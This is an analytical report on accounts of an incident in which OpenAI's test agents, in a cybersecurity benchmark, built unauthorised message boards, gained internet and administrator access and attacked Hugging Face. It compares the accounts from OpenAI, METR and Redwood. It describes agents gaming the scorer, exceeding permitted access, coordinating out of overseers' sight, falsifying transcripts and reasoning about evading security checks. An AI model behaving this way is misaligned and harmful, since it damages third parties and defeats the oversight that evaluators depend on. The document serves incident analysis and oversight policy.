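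OpenAI published a short notice on 21 July and added updates on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August it published a technical report of more than 30 pages and a plainer summary post. METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research published their investigation the same day. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including how the agents reasoned, how they worked together and whether they concealed their actions.

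| Account | Written by | Most useful to | Level | What a regulator could decide from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic timeline | Hugging Face | People and companies whose data the agents may have reached | Event | Whom to notify |
| July notices | OpenAI | Security teams | Event, with a brief statement of motive | Whether to demand more information or an immediate halt |
| August technical report and summary post | OpenAI | Other developers and regulators | Event, pattern and design | Whether to require monitoring and stronger safeguards in internal tests |
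| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood Research | Anyone checking OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour | Event and pattern | Whether stronger isolation is enough, or the agents' behaviour also needs a remedy |

Neither OpenAI nor METR offers a mechanistic account. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. METR could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR's investigators had to rely on records of what the model had done and could not test it under different conditions.

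### The July notices

On 21 July OpenAI called its findings preliminary but expressed little doubt about the motive. It said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and that "all evidence" suggested they were fixated on finding a solution. This explanation fails the prediction check. A reader would expect the models to stop once they had the answers, but METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers about two days before the main attack began.

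The notice also described the research model as "pre-release", which could suggest that OpenAI was about to launch it. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The difference matters to a regulator deciding whether to delay a product launch. OpenAI put the clarification at the top of the same page and referred to the earlier wording, so readers could see which claim it affected.

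Many people wanted a fuller explanation. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that one question was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them.

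Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, was harsher, telling Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that the notice was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He had some grounds, because OpenAI used the notice to encourage security teams to apply for access to its models. But OpenAI had made the connection with Hugging Face only the day before, so it could hardly have explained the cause in full. It could, however, have written "we suspect" instead of "all evidence suggests".

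### Unsolved tasks and missing safeguards

In August OpenAI named four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. Its most informative figures are about the seemingly impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that none of its models had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

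This pattern-level finding is useful because anyone planning another test can look for such tasks in advance. It does not establish that the unsolved tasks caused the attack. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board, and an agent with an unsolvable task may keep working for longer. OpenAI should remove the tasks if their difficulty itself mattered, but if the extra time mattered, limiting how long agents can work might help even when every task has a solution. OpenAI does not report repeating the test without the unsolved tasks, which could have helped separate the two explanations.

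The number of impossible tasks is also uncertain. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the way the task requires, compared with OpenAI's 22%. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct answer however an agent had obtained it, so some of the "solved" tasks may be impossible to solve honestly. If so, removing only the 198 unsolved tasks would leave at least 70 impossible ones in the benchmark.

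OpenAI also examined the missing safeguards. In a test it created after the incident, models compromised infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is better evidence of a cause than the figures on unsolved tasks, because OpenAI changed the settings and the rate fell. But it changed the software and the instructions together, so the result does not show which one lowered the rate.

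OpenAI also left out some of the figure's qualifications in the summary post. In one passage of the technical report, it calls the experiments "preliminary" and says it used the settings of Codex, its programming tool. In the summary post, it drops "preliminary" and refers to ChatGPT's settings. An auditor doing the tracing check should ask which product OpenAI tested. In both documents, OpenAI writes that the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe only the best result, and does not give the starting rate.

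Even a hundredfold reduction might not prevent another incident. Suppose 5% of the agents in a 20,000-agent test would try to compromise infrastructure under test conditions. The product settings would reduce that number from 1,000 to ten. METR found that a single agent had started the main message board in July and more than 50 others were using it within hours. The product settings would presumably make other agents less likely to join in, but OpenAI's figure does not show how much less likely a large attack would be.

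OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The scale was unusual, but OpenAI's own chronology shows agents leaving messages for one another on 12 May and gaining unauthorised internet access on 26 May. Several of its researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A regulator who had read only the word "outlier" might see little reason to require monitoring during training, when the earlier episodes occurred.

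### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI's staff noticed some of these episodes at the time, but the company did not stop the behaviour.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The agents continued to communicate |
| 27 June | Responders followed up a security alert and traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
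| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | OpenAI removed their access and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or realise how significant the agents' communication was. They thoroughly repaired a fault in one service and told the supplier about the weakness, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. The repair had closed one route but left the unsolvable tasks and a very persistent model in place, and nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests.

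The responders had good accounts of individual events, but an account of the pattern across them might have led to a different decision. For example, someone could have written, "When agents cannot complete a task, some look for other agents and for a way onto the internet, and this has now happened in several separate runs." Leaders could have understood this without technical knowledge, and it would have given them a reason to keep the tests switched off after the repair. An earlier explanation might also have affected training. The research model had learned during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced unauthorised communication.

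OpenAI's two August documents give different impressions of this failure. The technical report includes the alert of 27 June, when responders identified the message board again and on-call staff judged that the test could continue. That judgement points to the need for a clear rule on when to stop a test. OpenAI left the alert out of the summary post, so someone who read only the post could conclude that one team noticed a problem in May, that the warning did not reach others, and that the solution is a better way to pass on warnings. The post therefore fails the decision check. It is franker than the report about the early signals, though. OpenAI writes in the post that some of them "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the report only that they "could have".

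OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. In June, the test continued although nobody had explained why the agents were communicating, whereas the new rule makes the lack of an explanation a reason to stop.

Neither OpenAI nor METR explains why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the subject. A regulator considering a fine would have to ask OpenAI directly what the staff had seen, what they were allowed to stop and whom they told.

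### Looking for answers or studying the scorer

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, the program that would mark the agents' work. The agents expected the scorer to reject a correct answer if they had not found it in the intended way. They wanted to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it.

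METR had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
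| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two motives. The AI model also classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. The evidence that most agents had both motives is therefore stronger than the evidence for ranking one above the other.

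The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. Later in the same summary post, OpenAI describes agents that already had the correct answer and kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. The search for solutions helps explain why the agents looked beyond their test environment instead of giving up, but only their beliefs about the scorer explain why, as Cotra pointed out, they did not stop once they had an answer.

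"Reward hacking" covers both motives, so a board that had read only this term could not tell them apart. Whether the board needs to distinguish them depends on the repair. The judgements in the table are inferences from the accounts, since nobody has tested these repairs on the July agents.

| Repair | If the agents were looking for answers | If they were studying the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove test answers from outside platforms | Would probably help | Would do little, since they could already produce the answers |
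| Keep the scorer and its records out of the agents' reach | Would do little | Would protect the test results, though agents might still look for another way in |
| Remove impossible tasks, or reward agents for reporting them | Would probably help | Would probably help |
| Isolate agents from the internet and from one another | Would help if the isolation held | Would help if the isolation held |

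The last two repairs don't depend on the motive, so a board could approve both without settling the disagreement. OpenAI is strengthening its isolation and expanding its use of training that rewards models for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. But a regulator who relied on the July notice might have ordered only the first repair and believed the problem was solved.

Knowing about the scorer also helps a board recognise a bad repair. If OpenAI had told the agents that the scorer did not check their methods, they might have submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have recorded their cheating as success and overestimated what its models could do.

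### How many agents refused

OpenAI quotes several agents that declined to take part or objected to a particular tactic, and concludes that some ethical boundaries could remain active. It does not say how common such agents were. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack, and that ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did. Its search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A director who had read only OpenAI's examples might overestimate how far agents would restrain or report one another.

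The participation rate depends on the comparison group. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board attacked Hugging Face, or 58%. But METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, only 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. These figures suggest that most agents never found the message board, but that those that did were likely to join in. This supports preventing unauthorised communication, since a model that behaves well on its own may behave differently once it can read other agents' messages.

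### The limits of the outside investigation

METR's account is the best available check on OpenAI's, but OpenAI set many of its limits. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement excluded training, OpenAI's response, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR's account can therefore support claims about what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not OpenAI's claims about training or its promise that the new safeguards will work.

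The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of about $400,000 worth of computing on its models. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators say the additional visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. If they had published after their first visit, they would have relied on that first sample, which probably contained too many of the worst cases.

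OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest and marked where it had done so. At the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This statement is a good model for other incident reports because someone who has seen the missing material tells readers whether the redactions affect the findings.

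But the statement covers only METR's conclusions. OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. This may not matter to a study of what the agents did in July, but it could matter a great deal to a regulator investigating the training. METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

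There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. A different developer's model would have been a better choice for a second check, although it could also have made mistakes.

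Some of the transcripts were also unreliable. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of them, but these were small and obvious tests, so much less than 7% of the evidence was known to be false. More skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. METR also found that the agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks at both companies, which could matter to a California official deciding whether the incident involved deception under SB 53.

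A regulator should be careful about treating agreement between OpenAI and METR as independent confirmation. METR worked from transcripts OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew on METR's findings in its report. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. Agreement with Hugging Face is stronger evidence because the platform could observe the attack from its own side. For example, Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts show them losing access at the same time.
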